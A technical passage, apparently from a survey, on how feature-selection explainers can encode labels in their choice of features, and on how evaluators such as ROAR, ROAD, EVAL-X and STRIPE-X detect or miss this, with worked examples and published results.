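L2X's single pixel is the clearest case. Always answering "1", the most common digit in the test set, would also be right about 11.4% of the time, so the pixel is practically useless to anyone who doesn't know the code. The other 84.6 percentage points of accuracy depend on knowing how L2X chooses pixels.

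INVASE's result on MNIST is harder to interpret. Jethani and colleagues found that it selected much the same pixels for every digit and seemed to optimize poorly with so many features. A selection that hardly varies can't reveal much about the label. Some of the drop from 93.1% to 50.3% may instead come from the second predictor, which had to handle every possible subset, while INVASE's own predictor could specialize in the few it received.

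The X-ray test used only 300 images, about half of them showing cardiomegaly, so chance accuracy is close to 50% with a standard error of about 3 points. Neither 54.0% nor 52.3% is clearly better than guessing. Doctors diagnose an enlarged heart by comparing its width with that of the chest, so a useful selection should include the edges of both. Jethani and colleagues asked two radiologists to rank the selections of four methods on 50 X-rays by whether they gave enough information for a diagnosis. L2X had an average rank of 3.57 and INVASE 2.85, where 1 is best. The ranking alone would prove little about faithfulness, but it agrees with the predictor's accuracy, which doesn't depend on medical expectations.

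The tuning rule probably made the problem worse. Jethani and colleagues chose the sparsest setting that still predicted well, as many users would, and encoding the label in the choice of features lets a very sparse setting predict well.

### Two bits and a label

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, give an example small enough to check by hand. An input consists of two independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the label is their sum. Anyone who wants to be certain of the sum needs both bits, but this selector never shows more than one:

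| First bit | Second bit | Label | What the selector shows | Probability of the label given only that value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | First bit is 1 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Second bit is 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Second bit is 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing | 1/4 |

A predictor trained with this selector is always right, although the selector hides five of the eight bits in the table. The predictor doesn't need the values of the bits it receives, because the label is 2 whenever it receives the first bit, 1 whenever it receives the second, and 0 whenever it receives nothing.

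The last column gives the probabilities for someone who has the same value but doesn't know the selector's rule. For this person, a first bit of 1 leaves the label equally likely to be 1 or 2. The selector's choice of what to show supplies all the information this person is missing. Measured as $\log_2$ of one over the probability, that is 1 bit in three of the rows and 2 bits in the last, or 1.25 bits on average.

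The selector's choice also reveals the hidden bits. When it shows that the second bit is 1, the first must be 0, because otherwise the selector would have shown the first.

This example falls just outside the lemma as Jethani and colleagues state it, because it has three labels and only two features. It still works because the empty mask serves as a third signal. The selector shows 0.75 bits of the input on average, for a penalty of $0.75\lambda$, while showing both bits every time would incur a penalty of $2\lambda$. Both bits help determine the label, unlike an arbitrary pixel, so a person inspecting the selections would have no obvious reason to object.

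Oosterhuis and colleagues used a larger puzzle of this sort to test whether trained methods do the same. They took all 1,024 combinations of ten bits, arranged the bits in five pairs, and defined the label as the square of the number of pairs in which both bits are 1. Because they knew every input and label, they could closely approximate the lowest error possible for each average number of shown features when the choice of features reveals nothing about the hidden ones. L2X and INVASE both had errors below this limit, so their selections must have carried information beyond the shown values. This is stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy under a second predictor, because it doesn't depend on how well that predictor was trained.

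### Leaving out the feature that decides which others matter

A selector can also include almost every relevant feature but omit an important one. The feature most likely to be omitted is a *control-flow feature*, which determines which other features the label depends on.

Jethani and colleagues give the example of a hospital predicting the risk of death for patients with chest pain. One of its measurements is troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. If troponin is abnormal, heart imaging is the best guide to the patient's risk. If it is normal, the pain may have nothing to do with the heart, and a chest X-ray may be more informative. A selector can show the predictor heart imaging for the first group and the chest X-ray for the second. The predictor can then infer from the type of image whether troponin was abnormal, so troponin affects the prediction for every patient but never appears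 in an explanation.

Their lemma covers any label that follows a decision tree in which each leaf, or end point, uses a different set of features. For an input $x$, let $S(x)$ be the features used at its leaf, and $C(x)$ the control-flow features that lead there and are not used at the leaf. The proof compares two selectors:

- One shows both $C(x)$ and $S(x)$, which gives the predictor everything relevant.
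- The other shows only $S(x)$. Because no two leaves use the same set, the set itself tells the predictor which leaf applies, and the predictor can use that leaf's formula on the values it receives.

Both predict equally well, but with a price of $\lambda$ per feature, the objective for the second is higher by

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\,|C(x)|\,\big]$$

The optimum therefore never includes a control-flow feature. Any positive price is enough, so choosing a smaller $\lambda$ doesn't solve the problem.

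To measure how often this happens, Jethani and colleagues used artificial data with eleven features. The sign of the eleventh decides which of two formulas gives the probability of the label, and the formulas use separate sets of the other ten. A faithful selector should show the eleventh feature every time. Oosterhuis and colleagues later repeated the test with nearly the same formulas. These are the percentages of inputs for which each method selected the eleventh feature:

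| Features used by the two formulas | L2X, Jethani and colleagues | INVASE, Jethani and colleagues | L2X, Oosterhuis and colleagues | INVASE, Oosterhuis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 or 3–6 | 24.3% | 41.1% | 56.5% | 56% |
| 1–2 or 7–10 | 31.2% | 47.2% | 51.0% | 40.7% |
| 3–6 or 7–10 | 61.5% | 37.6% | | |

The lemma predicts 0% for an ideal optimizer. Jethani and colleagues attribute INVASE's higher rates to incomplete training, and L2X's to values of $k$ that allowed more features than needed. The last row fits the explanation for L2X. Both formulas in that row use four features and $k$ was 5, so L2X always had one extra selection, and it used that selection on the eleventh feature more often than in the other two rows.

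Ellinson and colleagues describe another way to hide such a feature that works even when the sets of other features don't help. In their example, a shop sells ice cream only when the temperature is at least 25°C. The selector can show the temperature on cold days and hide it on warm ones, so that a missing temperature means a warm day. In the artificial data, the eleventh feature is positive half the time, so a selector using this method would show it for about 50% of inputs. Several of the rates in the table are close to that, although incomplete training could produce similar numbers.

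An omitted feature is much harder to notice from scores than a one-pixel code. On the first dataset, INVASE's accuracy fell only from 71.3% to 66.8% when Jethani and colleagues switched to the predictor trained on random masks. L2X's accuracy rose from 67.1% to 68.4%, even though it had left out the eleventh feature for three quarters of the inputs. Checking INVASE's selected features for errors wouldn't have exposed its omissions either, since only 1.3% of those features were irrelevant.

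### Punctuation as a code in text

Text researchers call the selected words a *rationale*, and they met the same problem before L2X's one-pixel result. Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) call it degeneration in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*. In their simplest example, a selector picks the first word of every negative review and the last word of every positive one. The predictor is always right, but a reader learns nothing about the review from the one-word rationale.

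Researchers trained several models to judge whether beer reviews were positive about the beer's appearance. One negative review described a cloudy beer that looked "like swamp water". From this review, a jointly trained model whose selector also received a predicted label chose only ". looks", "no" and "no" as its rationale.

Their remedy adds a third network, trained to predict the label from the words that the selector left out. If the rationale is merely a code, all the real evidence is still among those words, so the third network does well and training penalizes the selector. With this network added, the rationale for the same review became "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing". This should work well against codes made of punctuation. It is less suited to catching a missing control-flow feature, which may not predict the label well on its own.

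Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) studied how such codes might begin in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*. They trained a selector to pick about 10% of each beer review without rewarding it for helping the predictor. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy. A second predictor, trained on full reviews, scored only about 58% on the same fragments, which suggests the fragments contained little real evidence.

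However, the 95% accuracy was on the training reviews and did not carry over to new ones. A working code would carry over, because the selector would apply it to each new review. The experiment therefore doesn't show a selector passing the label. It shows that a predictor readily learns to associate labels with meaningless fragments. Liu and colleagues argue that ordinary joint training can then strengthen these accidental associations. If full stops appear slightly more often in the rationales of positive reviews, the predictor learns to treat them as a positive sign, and the selector is rewarded for choosing them more often for positive reviews.

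Liu and colleagues tested for this by training a third network, an attacker, alongside the selector and predictor. The attacker picks words from a review to make the predictor output the wrong label. If the predictor treats a full stop as a sign of a positive review, the attacker only has to pick a full stop from a negative one. On three sets of beer reviews, the attacker succeeded very often against predictors trained jointly with the selector in the standard way. When the predictor was also trained to assign equal probability to both labels whenever it received the attacker's selections, the success rate was only about 50%, roughly what random guessing would give.

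This resembles the soundness test of Gupta and colleagues, which also looks for evidence supporting a wrong label. Its weakness is that real reviews often mix praise and criticism. An attacker can make a review of a bad-smelling beer look positive by selecting sincere praise of its taste, so not every successful attack reveals a code.

### Irrelevant nodes in self-explaining graph networks

A graph consists of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. In a self-explaining graph network, an extractor selects part of the graph and a classifier predicts the label from that part alone, as a selector and predictor do. In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) analysed common training objectives for these networks under idealized assumptions, including a classifier that already labels every graph correctly. They found that the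 best explanation under these objectives is the smallest part of the graph that still produces the right label.

In practice the classifier is still learning, so it can learn to associate a label with any part of the input. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues demonstrate this in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (2026), using graphs of red and blue nodes where the label depends only on whether blue nodes outnumber red ones. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, which are connected to nothing. The extractor can count the red and blue nodes, then pass the classifier only the violet node if there are more blue nodes and only the green node otherwise. The classifier then predicts every label correctly without receiving any red or blue nodes.

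This solution encodes the label even more purely in the choice of features than L2X's single pixel does, because the green and violet nodes are identical in every graph and their presence carries no information about the label. Azzolin and colleagues prove that such a solution achieves the lowest possible value of the training objective for five published kinds of self-explaining network.

They then trained several networks with their usual objectives, tuned to give small explanations. Besides the coloured nodes, they used digits converted into graphs of image regions, and sentences from film reviews. To test an explanation, they kept the highlighted part, removed varying portions of the rest, and ran both the extractor and the classifier again. If the highlighted part is really sufficient, the prediction should never change. The table gives the share of explanations that failed, next to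 the result of a simpler test that removes everything outside the explanation at once:

| Network and data | Accuracy | Typical explanation | Failed when portions of the rest were missing | Failed when all the rest was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMGNN, coloured nodes | 98.9% | Green and violet nodes | 86.8% | 54.1% |
| DIR, coloured nodes | 98.0% | Green and violet nodes | 70.2% | 27.7% |
| SMGNN, digits | 86.8% | Background | 99.5% | 68.9% |
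| DIR, film reviews | 82.5% | Punctuation and common words | 49.5% | 37.8% |
| GSAT, digits | 94.7% | The digit | 2.4% | 1.3% |

The simpler test is an ordinary removal-based score, and the coloured nodes show how it can miss a code. If only the green node remains, blue does not outnumber red because there are no nodes of either colour. The extractor selects the green node again, the prediction stays the same, and the explanation passes. Removing only some of the red nodes can reveal the code, because blue may then outnumber red, which makes the extractor switch to violet even though the green node is still there.

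The more thorough test can reject a faithful explanation, because a partly emptied graph may confuse the network. Azzolin and colleagues accept this risk because they prefer false alarms to missed codes. GSAT's 2.4% on the digits suggests that false alarms were not a serious problem there. It also shows that joint training doesn't always lead to a code, although the user has no direct control over whether it does.

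High accuracy doesn't show that a network's explanations are meaningful, and choosing between networks by accuracy can favor the one with meaningless explanations. In a separate experiment, Azzolin and colleagues trained networks to highlight irrelevant parts of the graph. On the digits, SMGNN's accuracy rose from 89.9% with ordinary training to 95.3% when trained to highlight the background, and DIR's rose from 41.8% to 94.7%.

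## Choosing an evaluator that notices encoding

L2X's single pixel, a lone full stop and a green node all gave away the label without offering any evidence for it. Puli and colleagues give one definition that covers all of these cases. Suppose a selector shows the subset of features $S$, and their values are $a$. Let $E_S$ be 1 for every input on which the selector picks exactly this subset, and 0 for every other input. The selector encodes if, for some shown subsets and values that occur with positive probability,

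$$p(y\mid x_S=a,\;E_S=1)\;\neq\;p(y\mid x_S=a,\;E_S=0)$$

Among inputs that share the shown values, the selector may choose $S$ for some and something else for the rest. If the labels are distributed differently in these two groups, the choice itself carries information about the label. If the shown values guarantee that the selector chooses $S$, the second group is empty and the choice adds no information.

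A selector that always picks the same subset or picks at random can't encode, but its selections may be useless as explanations.

### Three forms of encoding

In *position-based* encoding, the label is carried by the location of the shown values, which are themselves irrelevant. Puli and colleagues imagine a selector for diagnosing bacterial pneumonia that shows the patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair colour when a common cold is likely. The pixel L2X selects on the handwritten digits encodes the label in this way.

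*Prediction-based* encoding is harder to spot because the shown values look relevant. The selector predicts the label from the whole input, then shows whichever feature most strongly suggests that label. Suppose a reviewer writes that their day was terrible but the movie was "not great". The selector finds that the movie was bad and shows "terrible", which describes the day. Other reviews with the same opening go on to praise the movie, so the selector's choice to show "terrible" reveals the label, which the word's presence in that position would not determine on its own.

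*Marginal* encoding leaves out a control-flow feature, such as troponin in the chest-pain example. The values shown are real evidence, but a reader needs the missing feature to know how to use them.

### Weak and strong detection

An evaluator *weakly detects* encoding if no explanation that encodes can reach the evaluator's highest possible score. It *strongly detects* encoding if every explanation that doesn't encode scores above every explanation that does. Weak detection is enough for someone who can find the best-scoring explanation overall, but it offers little protection to someone comparing imperfect explanations or looking for the best one under a length limit.

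Puli and colleagues separate the two with an example that has three independent bits, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The label $y$ copies $a$ if $c=1$ and $b$ if $c=0$, and the copy is correct 90% of the time. An encoding selector shows only the bit that $y$ copies, not $c$. It meets the definition because, when $a=1$, the label is 1 with probability 0.9 if the selector chose $a$ and 0.5 if it chose $b$.

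A natural score is the average logarithm of the probability that a predictor gives to the actual label. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, a perfect predictor scores 0, and a fair guess between two labels scores −0.693. With all three bits, the best possible score is

$$0.9\ln 0.9+0.1\ln 0.1\approx-0.325$$

A predictor that takes the mask as input also reaches −0.325 from the encoding selector's single bit, because the bit's position reveals $c$. A jointly trained predictor therefore gives the encoding selector the maximum score.

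### The original model on masked inputs

The evaluator that takes the least compute is the original model with its weights frozen. It can't learn the selector's code, so an arbitrary code, such as a corner pixel that stands for "7", should get a poor score.

However, the score also depends on the values that replace hidden bits. In the three-bit example, suppose the original model is perfect and every hidden bit becomes 0. The encoder then scores −0.765, which is worse than guessing and seems to show that the evaluator detects encoding. But always showing $a$ scores −1.204 and always showing $b$ scores −0.765, even though the two bits play the same part in the data, because setting $c$ to 0 makes the model copy $b$. If hidden bits become 1 instead, the scores for $a$ and $b$ swap.

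Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this kind of distortion can be on photographs. Their ResNet50 classified 76.68% of ImageNet test images correctly, but its accuracy fell to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. A network trained from scratch on similarly damaged images reached 63.53%. Most of the evidence needed to classify the images therefore remained, and the original network failed mainly because the images were unfamiliar.

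In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) show how someone could game a removal-based score. They put a wrapper around a text classifier, with a detector that recognizes whether the input is a full review, only the highlighted words, or a review with those words missing. Full reviews go to the classifier as usual. When the highlighted words are missing, the wrapper sets the classifier's confidence in its original answer to 0. On film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness score of an attention-based method from 0.18 to 0.89, and that of randomly chosen words from 0.01 to 0.65, without reducing the classifier's performance on full reviews. This requires control over the model, so it matters most when the people who built the model also report the score.

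Prediction-based encoding can go undetected by a frozen model even without such a wrapper. A sentiment classifier will probably respond to "terrible" whether the word describes the film or the day.

### Retraining on masked inputs

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", to solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs:

1. Compute an attribution for every image in the training and test sets.
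2. Replace the top-ranked 10% of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the damaged training images, and measure its accuracy on the damaged test images.
4. Repeat the training five times and average the results, then do the same with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels removed.

If an attribution is good, removing the features it ranks highest should make accuracy fall quickly. Hooker and colleagues first tested this on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, using a ranking that put those four last. Without retraining, accuracy fell early and the ranking looked good. When the model was retrained after each removal, accuracy didn't fall until 75% of the features were gone and only the informative ones were left. On photographs, with retraining, several standard gradient methods were no better than a random ranking.

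ROAR detects attributions that score well only because damaged images confuse the original model. But if the mask reveals the label, the new network trained on the masked images can learn to predict the label from the mask. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of deciding whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good attribution marks the object, so ROAR removes it, and the new network can answer from the location of the hole. Accuracy stays high, so the good attribution gets a bad score.

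Rong and colleagues separate the two sources of information with an identity. If $x'$ is the image after removal and $M$ is the mask, then

$$I(x';y)=I(x';y\mid M)+I(M;y)-I(M;y\mid x')$$

where $I$ stands for mutual information. The left side limits the accuracy that the retrained network can reach. On the right are the information in the remaining pixel values, the information in the mask, and a correction for the part of the mask's information that the damaged image doesn't reveal. When one fixed colour fills every hole, a small network can tell removed pixels from original ones almost without error. The correction is then close to zero, and the mask's information counts in full.

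Masks can carry a lot of that information. On CIFAR-10, Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 only on the masks from standard attribution methods, without pixel values. Its accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for full images. Nobody had trained these methods to pass on a label. Their masks presumably follow the outlines of objects, and an outline is often enough to identify an object.

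Rong and colleagues make removed pixels harder to detect by replacing each with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. The four direct neighbours have weights of 1/6 and the diagonal ones 1/12. Where several removed pixels touch, a system of linear equations gives their values. They then compared how eight attribution methods ranked when the most important pixels were removed first and when the least important were. When a fixed colour replaced the removed pixels, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.01. With the new filling, it was 0.61. Retraining also no longer made much difference to the rankings, so they dropped it and named the resulting test ROAD, "remove and debias". Trędowicz and colleagues used this test for SEAMS.

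Researchers still use ROAD to guard against leakage, as in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), but ROAD doesn't remove every effect of mask shape. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred finished attribution maps before scoring them. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the model. Even so, it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. Some of this improvement could be deserved, since blurring can average out noise in a map and improve its ranking. That can't explain the result of their other experiment, which used random masks containing no information about a model. On photographs of birds, retrained accuracy was 71.0% after removing a random half of the pixels, but only 28.2% after removing one random rectangle of the same total area.

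Hiding the mask doesn't help with marginal encoding either. In the three-bit example, ROAR removes the bit that the encoder showed, which is the only bit related to $y$ once $c$ is known. The new model can then only guess, so the encoder gets the best possible ROAR score, even if a random bit replaces the removed one to hide which is missing. Always showing $a$ scores worse because removing it leaves $b$ and $c$, which still predict the label whenever $c=0$. ROAR therefore fails even at weak detection.

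### FRESH

*Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain et al., 2020) presents FRESH, a method that uses retraining to build an explainable text classifier. FRESH trains three parts separately. A support model learns to classify full texts. An extractor uses importance scores from that model, such as its attention weights, to keep a short part of each text, for example 30% of a film review. A new classifier then trains and predicts on the kept words alone, and its accuracy serves as the score.

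Jain and colleagues call these explanations faithful by construction because the final classifier has access only to the words the extractor kept. The explanations are faithful to that classifier, but they don't show why the extractor kept those words. Training the two separately removes one cause of encoding, because the extractor isn't rewarded for helping the classifier. An extractor that already encodes would still get a high score, because the classifier trains on its selections and can learn whatever code they contain.

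Attention weights alone can produce such an extractor. Puli and colleagues construct a small attention-based model that can approximate the correct probabilities arbitrarily closely on data with a control-flow feature. Its largest attention weight falls on the feature that determines the label and never on the control-flow feature, so keeping only the top-weighted feature gives a marginal encoding.

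Jain and colleagues use FRESH to test the features that the explanation keeps, but Puli and colleagues treat it as a test on the features left out. Their conclusion that it fails at weak detection still holds. In the three-bit example, the final classifier receives one bit that matches the label 90% of the time, so it scores −0.325, the same as it would with all three bits. It can reach this score without any information about whether the bit was $a$ or $b$.

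### A predictor trained on random masks

Because Jethani and colleagues train EVAL-X on random masks, it has to estimate $p(y\mid x_S)$, the probability of the label given the shown values and nothing more. The score for a selector is

$$\text{EVAL-X}=\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(y\mid x_S)\big]$$

averaged over real inputs and labels, with $S$ chosen by the selector.

Puli and colleagues prove that EVAL-X weakly detects encoding, meaning that no encoding selector can get the best possible score. No selector can have a higher average score than the full input, and a selector can match that score only if the values it shows give the same label probabilities as the whole input. The selector's choice depends only on the whole input, so in that case the choice adds no information about the label.

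Strong detection fails on the three bits. If $a=1$ and nothing else is known, $y$ is 1 with probability 0.7, the average of 0.9 and 0.5. The encoder's bit matches the label 90% of the time, so EVAL-X gives it $0.9\ln0.7+0.1\ln0.3$, or −0.441:

| Bits shown | Encodes | Predictor that reads the mask | EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| The copied bit and $c$ | No | −0.325 | −0.325 |
| The copied bit only | Yes | −0.325 | −0.441 |
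| Always $a$ | No | −0.611 | −0.611 |
| Always $c$ | No | −0.693 | −0.693 |

EVAL-X correctly scores the encoder below the selector that also reveals $c$. But if a user allows only a single bit, Puli and colleagues show that no other selector can score higher than the encoder. Limits like this are common because people want short explanations. REAL-X, an explainer that Jethani and colleagues train against such a predictor, also encoded under these conditions.

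Scoring by accuracy instead of log-probability removes even weak detection. EVAL-X assigns a probability of 0.7 to $y$ being equal to the shown bit, so it predicts that value and is right 90% of the time. The full input gives the same accuracy, so the encoder ties for first place. Puli and colleagues found such ties in their simulations with both accuracy and AUROC (a measure of how well a predictor ranks positive cases above negative ones), the two measures that Jethani and colleagues reported. A large drop in accuracy, like L2X's, is still strong evidence of a code, but a small drop does little to rule one out.

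Hsia and colleagues exploited the same two measures with a simple rule. The rule used only a classifier's predicted label for a film review, and showed the words in the review that were most typical of that label in the training data. EVAL-X's accuracy was 83.7% with 10 words and 92.4% with 100, compared with the classifier's 92.5% on full reviews. Hsia and colleagues count a drop of less than 10% as passing.

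Words typical of positive reviews are often good evidence that a review is positive. But for a mixed review, the rule would support a negative prediction just as readily by showing the negative half. Readers therefore can't learn from the score why the classifier chose one label over the other.

### Adding a penalty for encoding

Puli and colleagues turn their definition into a penalty. It measures how much the label and the selector's choice reveal about each other once the shown values are known:

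$$\phi=\mathbb{E}\big[I(E_S;\,y\mid x_S=a)\big]\qquad\text{STRIPE-X}=\text{EVAL-X}-\alpha\,\phi$$

The expectation is over the subsets and values that the selector shows, and the user chooses the weight $\alpha$. The penalty is zero exactly when the selector doesn't encode.

In the three-bit example, someone who knows only $a$ has 0.611 nats of uncertainty about $y$. Learning whether the selector chose $a$ changes this to 0.325 if it did and 0.693 if it didn't, or 0.509 on average. The penalty term is the difference between 0.611 and that average, 0.102. With the weight of 20 that Puli and colleagues use throughout, the encoder's score is −0.441 − 2.035, or about −2.48. The other three selectors in the table have no penalty and keep their EVAL-X scores, so the encoder drops from second place to last.

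An explanation that doesn't encode cannot score below the negative of the label's entropy, which is −0.693 for two equally common labels. A score below this bound therefore indicates encoding, so a user can test a single explanation without comparing it with others.

Puli and colleagues estimate the penalty by training another model to predict which subset the selector chose. This model always receives the shown values, and sometimes also the label. If the label improves its predictions, the choice and the label must share information that the shown values don't contain.

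Strong detection is a strict standard because it requires an evaluator to rank "always show $c$", which tells a reader nothing about the label, above a selector that shows the right bit but omits the reason for choosing it. This ranking makes sense if encoding disqualifies an explanation, because readers of an encoding explanation may wrongly conclude that the hidden features don't matter, but it makes less sense if explanations are ranked by usefulness.

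### Dogs, cats and movie reviews

To compare the evaluators on real images, Puli and colleagues built pictures from four square patches. Those on the left are plain blue or red, and those on the right are photographs of a dog or a cat. If the colour is blue, the top photograph determines the label, and if it is red, the bottom one does. They scored five explanations:

| Patches shown | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
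|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and the photograph that counts | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the bottom photograph | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Upper or lower colour patch, depending on the predicted label (position-based) | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| The patch whose own prediction best matches the full one (prediction-based) | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| Only the photograph that counts (marginal) | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

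Higher is better in every column. ROAR gives two of the encoding explanations the same score as the best one. It scores the position-based code lower, probably because the retrained network can infer the predicted label from which colour patch is missing. EVAL-X scores all three codes below the best explanation, but it ranks two of them above the bottom photograph, a non-encoding explanation. Only STRIPE-X scores all three codes below −0.69 and both other explanations above it.

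They also tested explanations that nobody had designed to encode. They generated 10,000 short reviews, each with one adjective for the writer's day and one for the movie. A second sentence either ended the review or said to swap the two adjectives. They asked Llama 3, a 2024 language model, for the sentiment about the movie and the words that explained its answer.

For a review with a "resplendent" day and a "hollow" movie, Llama 3 gave only "hollow" as its explanation. When the second sentence swapped the adjectives, Llama 3 gave only "resplendent". The second sentence affected which word the model chose, but the explanation left that sentence out. This happened on more than 70% of the data. It is marginal encoding, with the second sentence as $c$.

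The EVAL-X score was −0.497, above the −0.693 line. The estimated penalty term was 0.114, and the weighted penalty brought the STRIPE-X score down to −2.78. A much smaller weight of 2 would also have put the score below the line. These numbers cover only the 8,136 reviews with the five most common selections.

The prompt may have contributed to the omission. It asked for as few words as possible, but also for all the words that the model had looked at. These instructions conflict here because the second sentence matters in every review. But the worked examples in the prompt made it explicit that the second sentence determines which adjective describes the movie, so Llama 3 had the information it needed to include that sentence. The experiment shows that asking for complete explanations isn't enough to get them, at least from this model with this prompt.

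### When the evaluator's estimates are wrong

The proofs for EVAL-X and STRIPE-X assume correct probabilities, but in practice both scores come from trained networks. Puli and colleagues give an example of how this can fail, in which two bits determine the label and two other features are pure noise. If the evaluator has wrongly learned to predict 1 whenever it receives only the first noise feature, and 0 whenever it receives only the second, then a selector that works out the label and shows the matching noise feature gets a perfect score.

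EVAL-X is most likely to make errors on very short explanations. For a 784-pixel image, its random training masks keep 392 pixels on average, with a standard deviation of 14. A mask that keeps 50 pixels is about 24 standard deviations below the average, so EVAL-X will practically never have trained on one that sparse. It has to extrapolate there, much as the original model does on a mostly blank image. Jethani and colleagues compared EVAL-X with separate models trained for each feature subset and found similar scores, but that comparison is practical only when there are few subsets.

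An optimizer can search for these errors. In their other attack, Hsia and colleagues looked for a single word in each review that made EVAL-X output the label they wanted. With access to the evaluator's weights, they could find such a word whenever one existed. Without access, they trained four imitations of EVAL-X with different random seeds and chose each word by their combined vote. These single words gave an accuracy of 84.0% on the real evaluator. An evaluator used for the final score should therefore be inaccessible during training, and its designers should assume that others can build close copies.

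If the probabilities were right, no explanation could have a higher expected EVAL-X score than the full input, so a higher average score is a warning sign that is easy to check for. Puli and colleagues point to an experiment on photographs of retinas in which short explanations scored higher than the full input, and they attribute this to misestimation.

The penalty is even harder to estimate. It depends on whether the selector chose exactly $S$, so the model that predicts this event needs many examples of each subset. The image test had four patches, and the Llama 3 test used only the five most common selections. A selector that picks 50 pixels freely might never choose the same subset twice, which would leave almost nothing to learn from. Grouping pixels into a few large regions would make the test feasible, but it would then miss codes that use finer positions.

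### Choosing the penalty weight

Puli and colleagues prove that for any encoding explanation and any non-encoding one, a large enough weight ranks them correctly. Weaker codes need larger weights, and no single weight works for every case, so theory is of limited help in choosing one.

Their own image test shows how much the choice of evaluator can matter. The marginal explanation's penalty term must have been about 0.023, because a weight of 20 lowered its score by 0.46. At a weight of 10, it would have scored about −0.64, above the −0.69 needed to pass. If the evaluator could recognize every animal perfectly, the term would be 0.216, and a weight of 2 would be enough to make the explanation fail. The estimated term was about a tenth of this ideal value. The large weight made up for the difference, but it also magnifies errors, so at a weight of 20, an error of 0.01 in the penalty term changes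 the score by 0.2.

Rare encoding hardly affects the penalty. Suppose a selector for the three bits shows the copied bit and $c$ on 99% of inputs, but leaves out $c$ on a random 1%, determined by an unrelated feature of the input. Because both the omission and the information it carries are rare, the penalty term falls to about 0.000006. The weight would have to be about 63,000 to rank this selector below "always show $c$". A sensible user wouldn't want that, since the selector is right on almost every input.

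A simpler comparison is less sensitive to this problem. It uses a second predictor, trained on the selector's own masks so that it can learn any code, and measures the gap between that predictor's average log-probability and the EVAL-X predictor's. If both predictors give correct probabilities, the gap is zero exactly when the selector doesn't encode. The gap is 0.116 for the ordinary encoder and about 0.001 for the selector that encodes on 1% of inputs, so it shrinks only in proportion to how often the selector encodes. The comparison still depends on two well-trained predictors, but it needs no weight and doesn't require predicting the selector's exact choice.

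### Explaining the data or the model

Every evaluator here except the frozen original model is a new network, a limitation that Hooker and colleagues acknowledge for ROAR. When EVAL-X and STRIPE-X are trained on the true labels, they measure whether the shown features predict those labels. A doctor looking for signs of disease may want that measurement, but it provides little information about a particular classifier.

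Puli and colleagues note that the same methods can be applied to a model by replacing the true labels with labels drawn from the model's own output. EVAL-X then estimates how well the shown features predict that output. This is closer to measuring faithfulness, but a high score doesn't guarantee it. Suppose two columns of a table always contain the same value and the model uses only the first. A selector that always shows the second column gets the highest possible EVAL-X score and no penalty, even though the model ignores that column. The column predicts the model's output perfectly, and a constant choice can't encode. An experimenter can detect this only by going back to the original model, changing each column separately, and seeing which change affects the output.

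## When the explainer is told which label to explain

A label can also leak without a trained selector or a code for a predictor to learn. Many standard attribution methods take a class as input as well as the image or text. Petsiuk and colleagues made their heat map of the sheep for the class "cow", and the same method would give a different map for "sheep". In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) call such methods *class-dependent* and prove that when the class is the true label, the features a method highlights can predict that label better than the whole input can.

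A class-dependent method gives low scores to features that count against the requested class, so a reader who sees only the top-ranked features gets one-sided evidence. In an example from Jethani and colleagues, a patient whose discharge summary says "denies chest pain" has a 55% chance of returning to hospital, based on that summary. If the explanation leaves out "denies", the chance may appear to be 80%.

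### One bit that beats two

In an invented example, an input has two independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The label is 1 with probability 0.9 if both bits are 1, 0.1 if both are 0, and 0.5 if they differ. Someone who sees only one bit should therefore expect the label to match it with probability 0.7, the average of 0.9 and 0.5.

The explainer receives both bits and the true label, and shows one bit. If the bits agree, it shows either. If they differ, it shows the one that equals the label.

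| Case | Share of inputs | Probability of the label given both bits | Probability of the label given only the shown bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both bits match the label | 45% | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| The bits differ | 50% | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Neither bit matches the label | 5% | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The average log-probability is −0.509 nats for the full input and −0.399 for the single bit. The difference in accuracy is larger. The best prediction from both bits is right 70% of the time, but the shown bit equals the label 95% of the time.

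The whole gain comes from the inputs whose bits differ. Those inputs give no reason to prefer either label, but the explainer hides the bit that would show this. The probabilities in the last column are correct for someone who doesn't know the explainer's rule, so EVAL-X would give this result if it made no estimation errors. Learning the rule would raise the score further, to −0.199, but the leak occurs even without it.

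An explainer that receives only the two bits can't do this. Whatever rule it uses, the bit it shows matches the label 90% of the time when the bits agree and 50% of the time when they differ, so its score is always −0.611.

### Where the label comes from

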